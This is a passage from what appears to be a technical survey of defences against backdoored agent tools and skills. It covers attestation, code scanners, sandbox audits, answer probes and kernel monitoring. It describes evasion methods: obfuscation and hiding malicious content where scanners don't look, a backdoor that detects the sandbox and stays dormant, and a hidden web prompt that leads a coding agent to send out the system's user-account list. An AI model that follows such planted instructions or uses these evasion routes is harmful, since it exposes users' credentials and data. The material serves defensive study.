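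ACLE-MCP is designed to use measured code, but the main experiments don't demonstrate this because they simulated the evidence about the program. The reported response times therefore leave out the time that real attestation hardware would add. In a separate trial, the system verified signed reports from a TPM emulated in software, but those reports didn't cover every claim about the program. Ding and colleagues say their results show that the approach is feasible, not that it is ready for production.

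The gate also belongs to the provider. Ding and colleagues assume that every protected call passes through it, which is reasonable if an outsider has replaced the tool inside an honest provider's system. But a provider who wants to run a backdoor can send calls around the gate. To protect against that provider, the gate's own code would have to be measured, and the user's encrypted connection would have to end inside the gate.

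### What a matching measurement leaves open

As with a file hash, a match doesn't show that the approved code is harmless. Attestation also has limits of its own.

**Changes after measurement.** The hardware measures code when the machine loads it, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in the running tool may be able to change what the tool does without changing the measurement. A fresh nonce proves that the report is new, but the measurement in it may date from when the tool started, days or weeks earlier.

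**Scripts and data.** A clean script and a backdoored one give the same measurement if the measured virtual machine contains only an interpreter such as Node.js and fetches the email tool's script from a storage server. The developer can prevent this by including the script in the measured files, or by having a measured launcher hash each script and extend a register with the hash before running it. Configuration files need to be measured too, since one could set an address that receives archive copies of emails.

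A tool's measurement doesn't cover the outside services the tool depends on, such as the delivery service that sends an email tool's messages or the database that a search tool queries. ACLE-MCP can restrict which services a tool uses, but only those that the provider declares or whose traffic the system controls.

**Hardware flaws.** Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the hardware never signs a false measurement. An attacker who extracts a signing key from one processor can break this assumption by signing a report for any code. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways a remote attacker can't. With a remote tool, the operator or a cloud company has possession of the machine.

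The TPM runs its own firmware, which may contain flaws. Until a recent change to the TPM specification, users had no cryptographic way to confirm which firmware version a TPM was running, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices*. *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body responsible for the specification, describes a credential that confirms the current version and changes whenever the firmware does. A verifier could use it to reject versions with known flaws, but older TPMs don't support it.

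### Why the expected value is often missing

The verifier also needs a trustworthy reference value. If the operator supplies it, a match shows only that the server runs what the operator says it should, and a malicious operator can supply the measurement of a backdoored release. An outsider can calculate the value from reviewed source code only if the build is reproducible.

Wilde and colleagues tested how often this is possible. They collected 115 TEE deployments from a public list of open-source SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. For each, they looked for the source code and a reference measurement that was either published or could be calculated from a released program.

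| What the developers provided | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Neither source code nor a reference value | 22 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| A reference value only | 7 |
| Both | 27 |

The researchers could therefore test only 27 of the 115 deployments. They reproduced the measurements of seven by following the public instructions, and of three more with help from the developers. They could not reproduce the other 17, so outsiders could link the measurement to the source code in fewer than one in ten deployments.

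The known causes of failure were mostly ordinary build problems. The measurement of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework on SGX depended on the folder where the developers built it. Another project, Gramine, needed a different Linux distribution from the one in its documentation. Two programs created a new certificate during every build, which changed the measurement each time. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, included a signature made with an undisclosed key in its SGX version, so nobody outside the project could reproduce that version. For 11 of the 17 failures, the developers didn't respond and the cause remains unknown.

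Build tools that fix the exact version of every dependency seemed to make builds easier to reproduce. Among the commercial projects, the researchers reproduced three of the seven that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, but only three of the 57 that didn't specify a build system. These numbers are small, and teams that choose such tools may also be more careful in other ways.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. Another said one employee had spent five to six weeks on it, which suggests that a company that wants reproducibility can spare the staff time. The developer who prioritized it said customers liked the idea until they learned what verification involved, and then often settled for marking it off on a checklist.

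None of the 31 academic projects in the sample were reproducible, but many of them were probably prototypes. Even among the 84 commercial projects, only 12 percent were reproducible. The study didn't look specifically at agent tools, so the rate for tool servers could be different.

A company that runs its own tool server on rented cloud machines avoids this problem, because it builds the software and can calculate the expected measurement itself. It can then check, without publishing source code, that the cloud provider hasn't replaced the tool.

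Users of a closed-source tool can still record the measurement when they first connect and check later whether it has changed. This will reveal changes to the measured code, but not a backdoor that was there from the start. If users have tested the tool by examining its responses, a new measurement means those results may no longer apply. Legitimate updates change the measurement too, so users would have to repeat the tests after each one.

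## Finding malicious behaviour before use: code review, sandbox runs and test probes

Hashes, provenance records and hardware measurements can show which code runs, but a release with a backdoor can match all of them. To find the backdoor, somebody has to examine what the code does by reading it, running it in a sandbox, or sending the tool test inputs and comparing its answers with known good ones. Reading requires the tool's files, and a sandbox run requires at least a working copy. Test inputs require only permission to call the tool, so they are the only option for the user of a remote tool.

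### Automated code review

An automated review starts from the tool's source files and usually its description. For an email tool it might go as follows.

1. A scanner searches the files for patterns common in malicious code, such as reading a key file and then opening a network connection.
2. Many scanners also give the code and the description to a language model, and ask whether the code does anything the description doesn't mention.
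3. The scanner returns a verdict, usually to allow or block the tool, and often the lines that led to it.

Code review can find a backdoor before it is triggered, because the malicious code is in the file whether or not it runs. It misses the backdoor when the scanner never reads that code or doesn't recognize it as malicious.

Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built their test cases with MalTool, which has a language model write a malicious function and a second program run it in a controlled environment. The program keeps the function only if it does the intended harm and differs enough from earlier ones. With four commercial models, each accepted function cost between 1.3 and 3.3 US cents on average, and the models' safety training didn't stop them from writing functions for any of the 13 kinds of harm.

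The researchers produced 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each kind of harm. They then inserted the malicious functions into 5,727 real tools from public directories and kept another 4,846 real tools as harmless examples. One altered email tool sends the recipient, subject and text to the attacker's server before delivering the message as usual. The researchers ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the hidden one.

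The next table averages the scanners' results over the 13 kinds of harm. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, and Bandit and Semgrep search source code for suspicious patterns. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup were made for agent tools and use language models. False alarms are counted per repository rather than per tool, because the scanners judged a whole repository at once. The harmless tools came from 1,147 repositories.

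| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Real tools with malicious code missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VirusTotal** | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| **Bandit** | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| **Semgrep** | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| **Tencent A.I.G** | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| **Cisco MCP Scanner** | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| **AntGroup MCPScan** | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| **Alarm from any of the six** | 26% | 8% | 66% |

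The scanners' missed detections are hard to interpret without their false alarm rates. Tencent's scanner flagged 37 percent of the real tools with malicious code, but also 38 percent of the harmless repositories, so an alarm from it was almost no evidence of a backdoor. The same was true of an alarm from AntGroup's scanner. Bandit had a high detection rate, but it also flagged most of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers examined 200 tools from the harmless set that at least one scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

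Overall accuracy is misleading here as well. Hu and colleagues report 81.4 percent for the combined scanner, the highest figure in the study. But about 86 percent of their test cases were malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have scored higher.

Cisco's scanner was the only one whose alarms were both reasonably frequent and nearly always right, but its detection rate varied with what the malicious code did. Among the real tools with malicious code, it missed 14 percent of those that sent the tool's inputs to a remote server and all of those that planted false records in a database. This may be because sending data to an unfamiliar address stands out in most programs, whereas many tools are supposed to add rows to a database.

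### Code that the scanner can't read

Kan and colleagues got much better results from Cisco's scanner. They used only the component that compares a tool's code with its description, running it with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. They tested it on malicious updates from their ETUDE attack, which had succeeded almost every time when nobody reviewed the new code. The scanner rejected 98.3 percent of the malicious updates and allowed all 100 legitimate ones. But the malicious updates were repeated trials of only three attacks on a small text-tidying tool, so this result does not show how well the scanner would do on the variety of tools that Hu and colleagues tested.

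The researchers then obfuscated the same updates, rewriting the code so that it did the same thing but was harder for people and scanners to analyse. The rejection rate for malicious updates fell to 6.7 percent, and the attack succeeded in 85 percent of tasks despite the review. The scanner also became less reliable on harmless code, rejecting seven of 100 obfuscated legitimate updates and reaching no verdict on two.

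Honest developers obfuscate code too, mostly to stop others from copying it, so unreadable code doesn't prove bad intent. Kan and colleagues tried two more scanners, and neither could distinguish malicious code from harmless code.

| Scanner | Readable updates | Obfuscated updates |
|---|---|---|
| **SkillFortify** | Rejected all 3 malicious and all 20 legitimate | Allowed all 3 malicious and all 20 legitimate |
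| **SkillSpector** | Allowed all 3 malicious and all 20 legitimate | Rejected all 3 malicious and all 20 legitimate |

SkillSpector's behaviour could still be useful as a policy. If a company refused every tool it couldn't read and sent the rest to a reviewer like the one that caught 98.3 percent, an attacker would gain nothing by obfuscating. The company would lose some legitimate closed-source tools, but that seems acceptable when tools run with an employee's full privileges.

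A reviewer can also miss malicious code because the scanner never passes it on. In another test by Kan and colleagues, the reviewing model received only 2,000 characters of the source, which did not include the malicious part, and it allowed all 15 readable malicious packages. It had blocked 14 of the 15 when given the full source.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, found that gaps like this are common. They surveyed nine scanners for skills, and each skipped some content, such as certain folders, file types or the end of a long text. They then disguised 1,613 malicious skills from a public archive and tested eight of the scanners. When they moved the malicious content to places a scanner didn't inspect, over 90 percent of the skills got past every scanner. When they reworded the content without moving it, over 80 percent got past most of the scanners that rely on fixed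 rules. The disguised skills still worked in Codex and Claude Code.

These numbers are for an attacker who has read the scanner's rules and keeps adjusting the skill until the scanner stops flagging it. Such an attacker is realistic for open-source scanners, which anyone can run. A scanner that only the marketplace can run would give the attacker fewer chances to test changes.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

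Hu and colleagues suggest that scanners check whether a tool's code matches its stated purpose, since the same action can be normal in one tool and suspicious in another. For example, a password manager is expected to read a password file, but a calendar is not. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) turned this idea into a systematic check for skills.

They list 29 capabilities that a skill might have, including reading files, contacting the network and using credentials. For a skill $s$, the set $D(s)$ contains the capabilities that its description and metadata declare. The set $A(s)$ contains those that its code and instructions actually use. The check then computes two differences:

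$$U(s) = A(s) \setminus D(s), \qquad O(s) = D(s) \setminus A(s)$$

$U(s)$ is the set of capabilities the skill uses but doesn't declare, and $O(s)$ is the set it declares but doesn't use. Suppose a calendar skill declares network access and file writing, but its code uses network access and credentials. Then $U(s)$ contains credentials and $O(s)$ contains file writing. The undeclared use of credentials is more worrying, because nobody who read the description would have agreed to it.

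To fill the two sets, ordinary programs parse the code and the structured metadata, and a language model reads the prose. The system also traces how data moves through the code, for instance from a secret setting, through an encoding step, to a network request. Each step can be harmless on its own, so a scanner that looks for single capabilities could miss the combination.

Wu and colleagues applied the check to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found at least one difference in 80 percent of them, or 91 percent when they included differences too unusual for their categories. A marketplace that blocked every skill with a difference would therefore lose most of its skills. Most of the differences look like poor documentation. The researchers' classifier, which relies partly on a language model, attributed 81.1 percent of the differences it labelled to oversight and 18.9 percent to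 bad intent. The 18.9 percent reflects predictions about individual differences, not a count of confirmed attacks.

The differences are more useful as evidence for a further judgment. Wu and colleagues gave them to a language model and had it decide whether each of 906 skills was malicious. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.949 out of 1. The scanners they compared it with did worse.

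The method has limitations, some of which the researchers describe. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it follows data only within a single file, so it can miss a credential that one file reads and another sends. It can also miss code that chooses which function to call only at runtime.

A list of 29 capabilities is also fairly coarse. An email skill must contact the network and handle message text to do its job. If a new release adds a blind-copy address, as postmark-mcp did, the skill uses no capability it hadn't already declared, so $U(s)$ would probably stay the same.

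### Running the tool in a sandbox

Obfuscation hides code's behaviour from a reader, but the code still has to carry it out when it runs. A sandbox run lets reviewers watch for that behaviour where the tool can cause no damage.

1. The auditor installs the tool in an isolated environment with fake credentials, files and online services.
2. An agent in this environment carries out ordinary tasks with the tool.
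3. The auditor's software records which files the tool opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts.
4. The software compares this record with the tool's declared function and raises an alert if the tool did something else.

Testing software for malicious behaviour before use is older than AI agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) mentions Hulk, a system that ran 48,332 browser extensions on web pages that adapted to whatever each extension looked for. It also mentions SkillExplorer, which held test conversations with 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020.

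Kan and colleagues built an auditor of this kind and ran it 60 times on their tool. It raised an alert in all 30 runs of the malicious updates and in none of the 30 runs of the harmless original, whether the code was readable or obfuscated. The tool completed its normal task in every run.

They modelled the auditor on SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues designed for skills. SkillDetonate faces a problem that sandboxes for ordinary malware don't. Suppose a skill tells the agent to read an SSH key and include it in a "diagnostic report" for a website. The operating system's records show that the agent's process read the key and later contacted the website, but an agent also reads many files and contacts many addresses during legitimate tasks. Between the two events, the key passed through the language model as text, where the operating system can't track it.

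SkillDetonate solves this with markers.

1. When the agent or a script reads a sensitive file, SkillDetonate adds a recognizable marker to the data it receives.
2. If the marker later appears in the agent's text, in another file or in a network request, SkillDetonate knows where the data came from.
3. If a program compresses or encodes the data, the marker may no longer be recognizable. SkillDetonate then reconstructs the route from the operating system's records of which process read and wrote which file.

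SkillDetonate also handles skills whose real instructions appear only while they run. When a skill produces new instructions, it passes them to the agent so that the run continues into the next stage of the attack.

Ji and colleagues report that SkillDetonate detected 97 percent of the skills in a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, with a false-positive rate of 2 percent. It detected 87 percent of real-world malicious skills, and disguising them made little difference. The best rule-based scanner's detection rate fell from 99 percent to 10 percent when the researchers reworded the malicious content.

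A 2 percent false-positive rate is low for this field but still significant for a large marketplace. If 100 of 10,000 new skills were malicious, SkillDetonate would catch about 97 of them and flag 198 harmless ones. Reviewers would then have to examine nearly 300 skills by hand instead of 10,000.

### Behaviour that a sandbox run misses

A sandbox run shows only what the tool does during that run. Kan and colleagues confirmed this with the two variants of their tool that don't attack on every call. One attacks only on particular inputs, and the auditor raised an alert only when the test happened to include them. The other holds off its attack when it detects a sandbox, and it detected this one from a technical detail of how the sandbox handled user accounts. The auditor approved this second variant in all ten runs, five with readable code and five with obfuscated code. Outside the sandbox,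 the same files carried out the attack all ten times.

Code review caught the readable version of that variant but allowed the obfuscated one, which shows that an attacker can hide from both review and sandbox runs. The researchers reviewed each version only once, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it suggests that the two checks are worth using together, since an attacker then has to evade both.

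This variant detected the sandbox from a detail of Kan and colleagues' own set-up, and they don't claim that SkillDetonate has the same weakness. Changing that detail would defeat this variant but not one that looked for some other sign. Making a sandbox more like a real user's machine leaves fewer signs to find.

A malicious skill can also pass a sandbox run because of how the agent behaves. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, confirms each one by running it and checking the records for the expected connections, file accesses and commands. Some attempts fail because the agent never uses the skill, and others because the model recognizes the planted instruction and refuses it. A marketplace that tests skills with one cautious model could therefore approve a skill whose attack succeeds on its customers' less cautious models. For skills that act through instructions, it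 makes sense to test with several models and record refusals as warnings.

The auditor also has to know what to look for in the traffic. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp sent its extra copies through Postmark itself, so exposing it would have required a sandbox with a stand-in for Postmark's service that recorded each message's recipients.

Cost limits how many situations an auditor can try. Kan and colleagues compared their sandbox audits of a long document with earlier code reviews.

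| | Code review | Sandbox audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time** | 18.0 seconds | 112.8 seconds |
| **Estimated model fees** | $0.0046 | $0.0070 |

The comparison is rough because the reviews and audits weren't matched runs of the same task. At these rates, 1,000 audits would cost about $7 and take 31 hours one after another, or much less in parallel. Most companies could afford one audit per update. But testing ten inputs in each of five environments would take 50 audits per update, or about an hour and a half one after another, and would still leave other inputs and environments untested.

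Researchers have saved time by scanning the code first and running only what looks suspicious. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, Yi Liu and others collected 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 (4.4 percent) that an initial scan had picked out. This is a sensible way to find many malicious skills quickly, but as a defence it loses much of the benefit of a sandbox, because a skill that gets past the scan through obfuscation is never run in the sandbox, which would have exposed it.

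### Comparing a tool's answers with earlier ones

A user who can call a tool but can't inspect it can still test its answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of the same name that records a tool's answers while it is trusted and compares them with its later answers. The system can detect when a tool's behaviour has changed. It can also pick out the right tool when others, which the paper calls squatters, have copied its description.

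Take a tool that converts units of measurement.

1. When somebody approves the tool, ProbeID generates test inputs, called probes, from its input schema. They include extreme values, every option on a list, and requests with and without the optional fields.
2. ProbeID sends the probes to the approved tool and stores the answers. It removes details that change with every call, such as the time and the request number.
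3. Before an agent uses the tool again, ProbeID picks some of the stored probes at random, without revealing which, and sends them to every tool that claims to be the converter.
4. It gives each answer a distance from the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages the distances for each tool.
5. It selects the tool with the smallest average, provided that this average is small enough and clearly below the next one. Otherwise it makes no choice and leaves the decision to the application or the user. If there is only one candidate, its average just has to be small enough.

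If a tool was already giving corrupted answers when ProbeID recorded them, ProbeID will accept the same answers later.

### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the number of probes. If the trusted tool is among the candidates, picking the one with the smallest average distance gives a correct tool with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2(n+k)}{\delta}$$

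- $m$ is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- $n$ is the number of tools in the registry at the start, and $k$ is the largest number of squatters that may join them, so $n+k$ is the largest possible number of candidates.
- $\delta$ is the probability of error that the user is willing to accept.
- $\gamma$ is the margin, the smallest gap between a wrong tool's expected distance from the stored answers and the trusted tool's. If the trusted tool always repeats its answers exactly, and a squatter gives a completely different answer to half of all probes, the margin is 0.5.

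The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the average of $m$ independent distances between 0 and 1 lies $\gamma/2$ or more from its expected value with probability at most $2e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. With $n+k$ candidates, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $2(n+k)e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. If it happens to none of them, the trusted tool's average stays below every wrong tool's, because its expected value is at least $\gamma$ below theirs. Setting $2(n+k)e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$ below $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

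For a margin of 0.5, ten candidates and an accepted error of 5 percent, the calculation is

$$m > \frac{2}{0.25}\,\ln\frac{20}{0.05} = 8 \ln 400 \approx 47.9$$

so 48 probes per candidate are enough. Squatters can't raise this number much by flooding the registry. With 100 candidates instead of ten, it grows only to 67, although the total number of calls rises from 480 to 6,700. A smaller margin matters far more. If the squatter gives wrong answers to only one probe in ten, the margin is 0.1 and each of the ten candidates needs 1,199 probes.

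These numbers apply to a rule that always picks a tool. The full procedure declines to choose unless there is a clear gap between the best candidate and the next one. For a given number of probes, the researchers' second theorem guarantees a correct decision at the same error level only if the margin is twice as large. With a margin of 0.5 and ten candidates, the full procedure therefore needs 192 probes instead of 48 for this guarantee.

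The proof also assumes that ProbeID chooses probes at random and that one call doesn't affect the next. A tool that stores data between calls breaks the second assumption.

### Probes on real tools and in a working agent

In tests on stored answers from real services, ProbeID picked the right tool in 95.6 percent of cases with eight squatters present. Methods that choose by description did little better than guessing, since the descriptions were identical. The choice of distance measure made little difference in these tests. Checking whether two answers were equal worked as well, and it needed fewer probes on tools that always give the same answer. For tools whose answers vary, a statistical comparison of the whole set of answers was more tolerant of that variation.

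Chen and colleagues also repeated the same probes on 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions.

- Three weather tools had legitimate content updates.
- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation gave increasingly different answers, until after 55 days they had nothing in common with the original ones.
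- Three tools changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation. Their developers' toolkit accepted a range of versions of another library, and the installer had picked a different one.

The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these changes, so a changed answer is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an attack. For the last three tools, a hash of the resolved dependencies would have revealed the cause immediately.

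Chen and colleagues tested whether probes protect a working agent by running 16 tasks in which malicious versions had replaced some of the tools. They then repeated every call, with the same inputs, on the trusted version of the tool. If the answers differed, the agent had received a corrupted value.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls with a corrupted answer** | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
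| **Tasks with at least one corrupted answer** | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

ProbeID also refused 102 calls, but none in a run with only the trusted tools. The benchmark's own measure of success stayed at 100 percent with or without corrupted answers, so a company that judged its agents by completed tasks wouldn't have noticed the attack.

Nine of 16 is still more than half. All the remaining corruption came from two tools whose malicious versions returned correct results for every stored probe. One worked on data objects that an earlier call had to create, and the probes referred to objects that didn't exist. The other had an input schema that allowed only seven different probes. More probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool. Someone who knew the tools could have written better ones by hand, such as one that creates an object and then queries it.

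In this experiment, ProbeID sent every stored probe at each check, up to 512 calls, which can take minutes on a slow remote tool. Sending all of them also loses the secrecy in step 3. If an attacker can learn which inputs are probes, they can make the tool answer those correctly and corrupt its other answers.

Secret random probes are much harder for an attacker to prepare for. If a malicious tool answers correctly on 90 percent of the stored inputs, the probability that it passes all 48 random probes is about $0.9^{48}$, or 0.6 percent. The attacker can make detection less likely by corrupting fewer answers, but the attack then does less damage.

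### Why a tool that leaks data can pass

The analysis above covers only tools that return wrong answers. A tool that sends the user's data to an attacker and then returns the correct answer has a distance of 0 from the stored answers on every probe. Its margin $\gamma$ is also 0, and the required number of probes grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool would tie with the trusted one if both were available, and would pass the check if it had replaced the trusted one.

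Postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have passed for this reason. The gap is most serious for remote tools, because their users can't review the code or run it in a sandbox.

An auditor can send the same probes to a local tool inside a sandbox. Chen and colleagues require a sandbox for any tool that does more than read, since every probe of an email tool would otherwise send a real email. With a stand-in for Postmark's service in the sandbox, an auditor could have checked who received each message as well as what the tool replied, and the first probe would have exposed the extra recipient.

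## Watching the tool's process: system calls, files and network connections

A backdoor can stay dormant during a sandbox test and then act weeks later on the user's machine. A monitor watching the tool's process on that machine can record the attack as it happens, and can stop it if the monitor also enforces rules.

### The system calls behind one tool call

An ordinary program can't access the disk or the network by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each of these requests is a system call. In slightly simplified form, these are the ones that matter most here:

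- `open` and `read` give the program access to a file and copy its contents into the program's memory.
- `connect` opens a network connection.
- `send` and `recv` pass data over the connection.
- `close` ends the use of a file or connection.

To carry out a `sendEmail` call, the tool server might read a settings file, connect to Postmark, send the email and receive a confirmation. If its code also steals an SSH key, the process has to open the key file, read it and send the contents somewhere. The agent's record shows only one ordinary call, but the kernel handles each of these steps.

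The malicious updates that Kan and colleagues built ran inside the tool's existing process, so a monitor that checked only for new processes would have missed them. A monitor that recorded file access and network connections could have caught them.

A backdoor can steal some data with very few system calls. Postmark's API token reaches the server as an environment variable, so it is already in the process's memory, as is the text of the email. A backdoor can read both without making a system call. It still needs system calls to send them to another machine, so the network is the most useful place to watch for stolen data.

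### Comparing short sequences with a baseline

In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed recognizing a Unix program by the short sequences of system calls it normally makes.

1. Record the system calls of the program during normal use, keeping their names and order but not their arguments, such as file names and addresses.
2. Slide a window of fixed length over each recording, one call at a time, and store every sequence that appears in it. This collection is the baseline.
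3. Slide the same window over a new recording and count the sequences that are missing from the baseline.
4. Raise an alarm if the share of unseen sequences exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the email tool normally makes seven calls: open, read, close, connect, send, recv, close. A window of three gives a baseline of five sequences:

- open, read, close
- read, close, connect
- close, connect, send
- connect, send, recv
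- send, recv, close

A version with a backdoor reads a second file before sending the email and makes a second upload afterwards. Its calls are open, read, close, open, read, close, connect, send, recv, close, connect, send, recv, close. A recording of $n$ calls contains $n-k+1$ windows of length $k$, so these 14 calls give 12 windows. Three are missing from the baseline:

- read, close, open
- close, open, read
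- recv, close, connect

The share of unseen windows is therefore 3/12, or 25 percent.

Longer windows make the method more sensitive, but they also require more recordings of normal use to avoid false alarms. With windows of two calls, the only unseen pair would be close followed by open. The second upload would look normal, because the tool already connects after closing a file.

A fuller baseline can hide the attack. If the recordings included an email with an attachment, for which the tool reads two files in a row, the first two unseen windows would count as normal. The third would too if the recordings showed the tool sending two emails without rereading its settings.

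A backdoor that adds an extra recipient, like the one in postmark-mcp, may not change the sequence of calls. The tool can make the same seven calls as before, with only a few more bytes in the data it passes to `send`. None of the five windows is then new, so the backdoor scores zero. Recording the files and destinations wouldn't help either, because they are also the same.

### Recording events in the kernel

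Many current Linux monitors use eBPF, which runs small programs at chosen points inside the kernel. Before loading each program, the kernel checks that it can't crash the system. An eBPF program can record a system call's arguments as well as its name, so the monitor can report which file a tool opened and which address it contacted.

MCP Dev Summit slides on auditing MCP servers describe two places to attach eBPF programs. At kernel probes, the programs can observe what a process does, while at Linux Security Modules hooks they can also block an action before it happens. Using these hooks requires Linux 5.7 or later with the feature enabled.

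The slides suggest judging the risk of a file access partly by its mode. The monitor would treat opening a file only for reading as expected, and flag writing to an unexpected path or creating a file outside the usual folders. This is a reasonable way to detect tampering, but a tool can steal an SSH key just by reading it. To detect theft, the monitor also needs a list of files that the tool has no reason to read.

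A single rule can check both the arguments of system calls and their order. *BPFENCE*, the system in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), has a test rule for a process that reads a sensitive file and later opens a network connection. An email tool reads its settings file and connects to Postmark on every normal call, so the rule would have to treat SSH keys as sensitive but not the settings file.

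A monitor can also run inside the tool's process. Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026) describes a sensor from the company BlueRock that starts before the tool's own code and logs MCP messages, subprocesses and every Python module the tool loads. It records the SHA-256 hash of each module file, which could reveal code that arrived after a hash check at launch. The messages and modules appear in the same log, so an investigator has less to piece together than with kernel events alone. However, malicious code in the same process may be able to interfere with the sensor.

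A kernel monitor is harder for the tool to reach, but installing one requires a privilege that an attacker could abuse. The slides describe the Linux permission for loading eBPF programs as safer than full administrator rights. In *KRAKENGUARD*, Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues consider this permission too broad, because a compromised process that holds it can trace sensitive activity or access kernel memory. The permission should therefore belong to a separate monitoring service and never to the tool server.

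### Linking events to a tool call

A developer's machine constantly accesses files and opens network connections, and most of this activity has nothing to do with the agent. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links the relevant events to what the model wrote.

1. AgentSight follows the agent's process and all its descendants, and discards events from other programs inside the kernel.
2. It records the agent's exchanges with the model by attaching probes to the encryption library, where the text is still readable.
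3. It links a system event to a model response if the event occurs shortly afterwards, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the event's arguments.
4. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, a software project's instructions directed a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model correctly identified the attack. This is a single demonstration, and the paper gives no false-positive rate.

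The test attack used planted instructions, which suits AgentSight's method because the model's text can contain the same commands and addresses as the system events. If the backdoor is in the tool's code, the stolen file's name never appears in the model's text. A file read with no match in the model's text could be a clue, but a weak one, since tools also read libraries, certificates and settings that the model never mentions.

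A long-running tool server makes it harder to link system events to tool calls, because one server process handles every call. The process tree shows that the server opened a file but not which call caused it. The MCP Dev Summit slides propose tagging each MCP request with an identifier that covers the whole process tree the request sets off, without changing the tool's code. If a tool delays an action until after it replies, the action is still hard to match to the right call, but the monitor can record it if it keeps events that match no call.

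Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs of each task with and without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding a code repository** | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| **Writing code** | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| **Compiling a repository** | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown was 2.9 percent, which users are unlikely to notice. With so few runs, some of the differences could be due to chance.

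### Restricting files, programs and destinations

A monitor that only records events may report a theft after the data has gone. To prevent the theft, the system has to refuse the file access or the connection. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, do this by running each MCP server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. For an email tool, AgentBound would work like this:

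1. A manifest that comes with the server lists the general capabilities it needs, such as outgoing network access and reading environment variables.
2. The user approves the specifics, here the address of Postmark's service and the variable that holds the API token.
3. AgentBound starts a container that contains only the approved folders and variables, and installs the server's package in it.
4. It looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and sets the container's firewall to block all other outgoing traffic.

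The list of approved hosts is called an egress allowlist. A backdoor running inside this container can't read the user's SSH key, because the file isn't there, and can't send the email's text to a server that isn't on the list.

Because of the order of the last two steps, the network is open while the package installs. A package that runs malicious code during installation could therefore send out any data already in the container. Firewall rules based on IP addresses are also imprecise, because unrelated websites can share an address and a legitimate service can move to a new one.

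Bühler and colleagues first tested a server they had written to steal an SSH key. It stole the key when it ran without restrictions. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with full restrictions it couldn't read the key.

They also tested AgentBound on malicious servers from public collections. A Google Maps server built a new destination address from character codes at runtime, so a search of the source code would not find it. AgentBound blocked the connection because its firewall checks the final address. It did not stop a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another tool. It also did not stop an attack on a flaw in a server's database queries.

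AgentBound prevented nine attacks. According to the paper, these were all the attacks that targeted system resources and exceeded the permissions. Enforcing permissions blocks such attacks almost by definition, so the result shows that the enforcement worked but not what share of real backdoors it would stop.

The restrictions added little delay. Starting a server took 89 to 321 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 181 to 433 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. Once the server was running, common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

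Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, released as open source in May 2026, uses eBPF in the kernel to enforce rules on files, programs and network destinations. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested it with a tool that sent stolen data directly to a server that wasn't on the list of permitted destinations. They ran three trials in each of seven configurations. The tool leaked data in all nine trials without the eBPF controls and in none of the 12 with them, while a harmless tool completed all its calls in every configuration. The rules restrict where a process can send data but don't check the data itself, and Aun and colleagues also leaked data through a permitted destination.

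MCPGuard-Dynamic can apply a new set of rules for each tool call, which is useful because one server often runs many tools. If a mail server has one tool that attaches files and another that reads delivery statistics, rules for the whole server must let both tools read the attachments. Per-call rules can allow access to the attachments folder only while the tool that attaches files is running.

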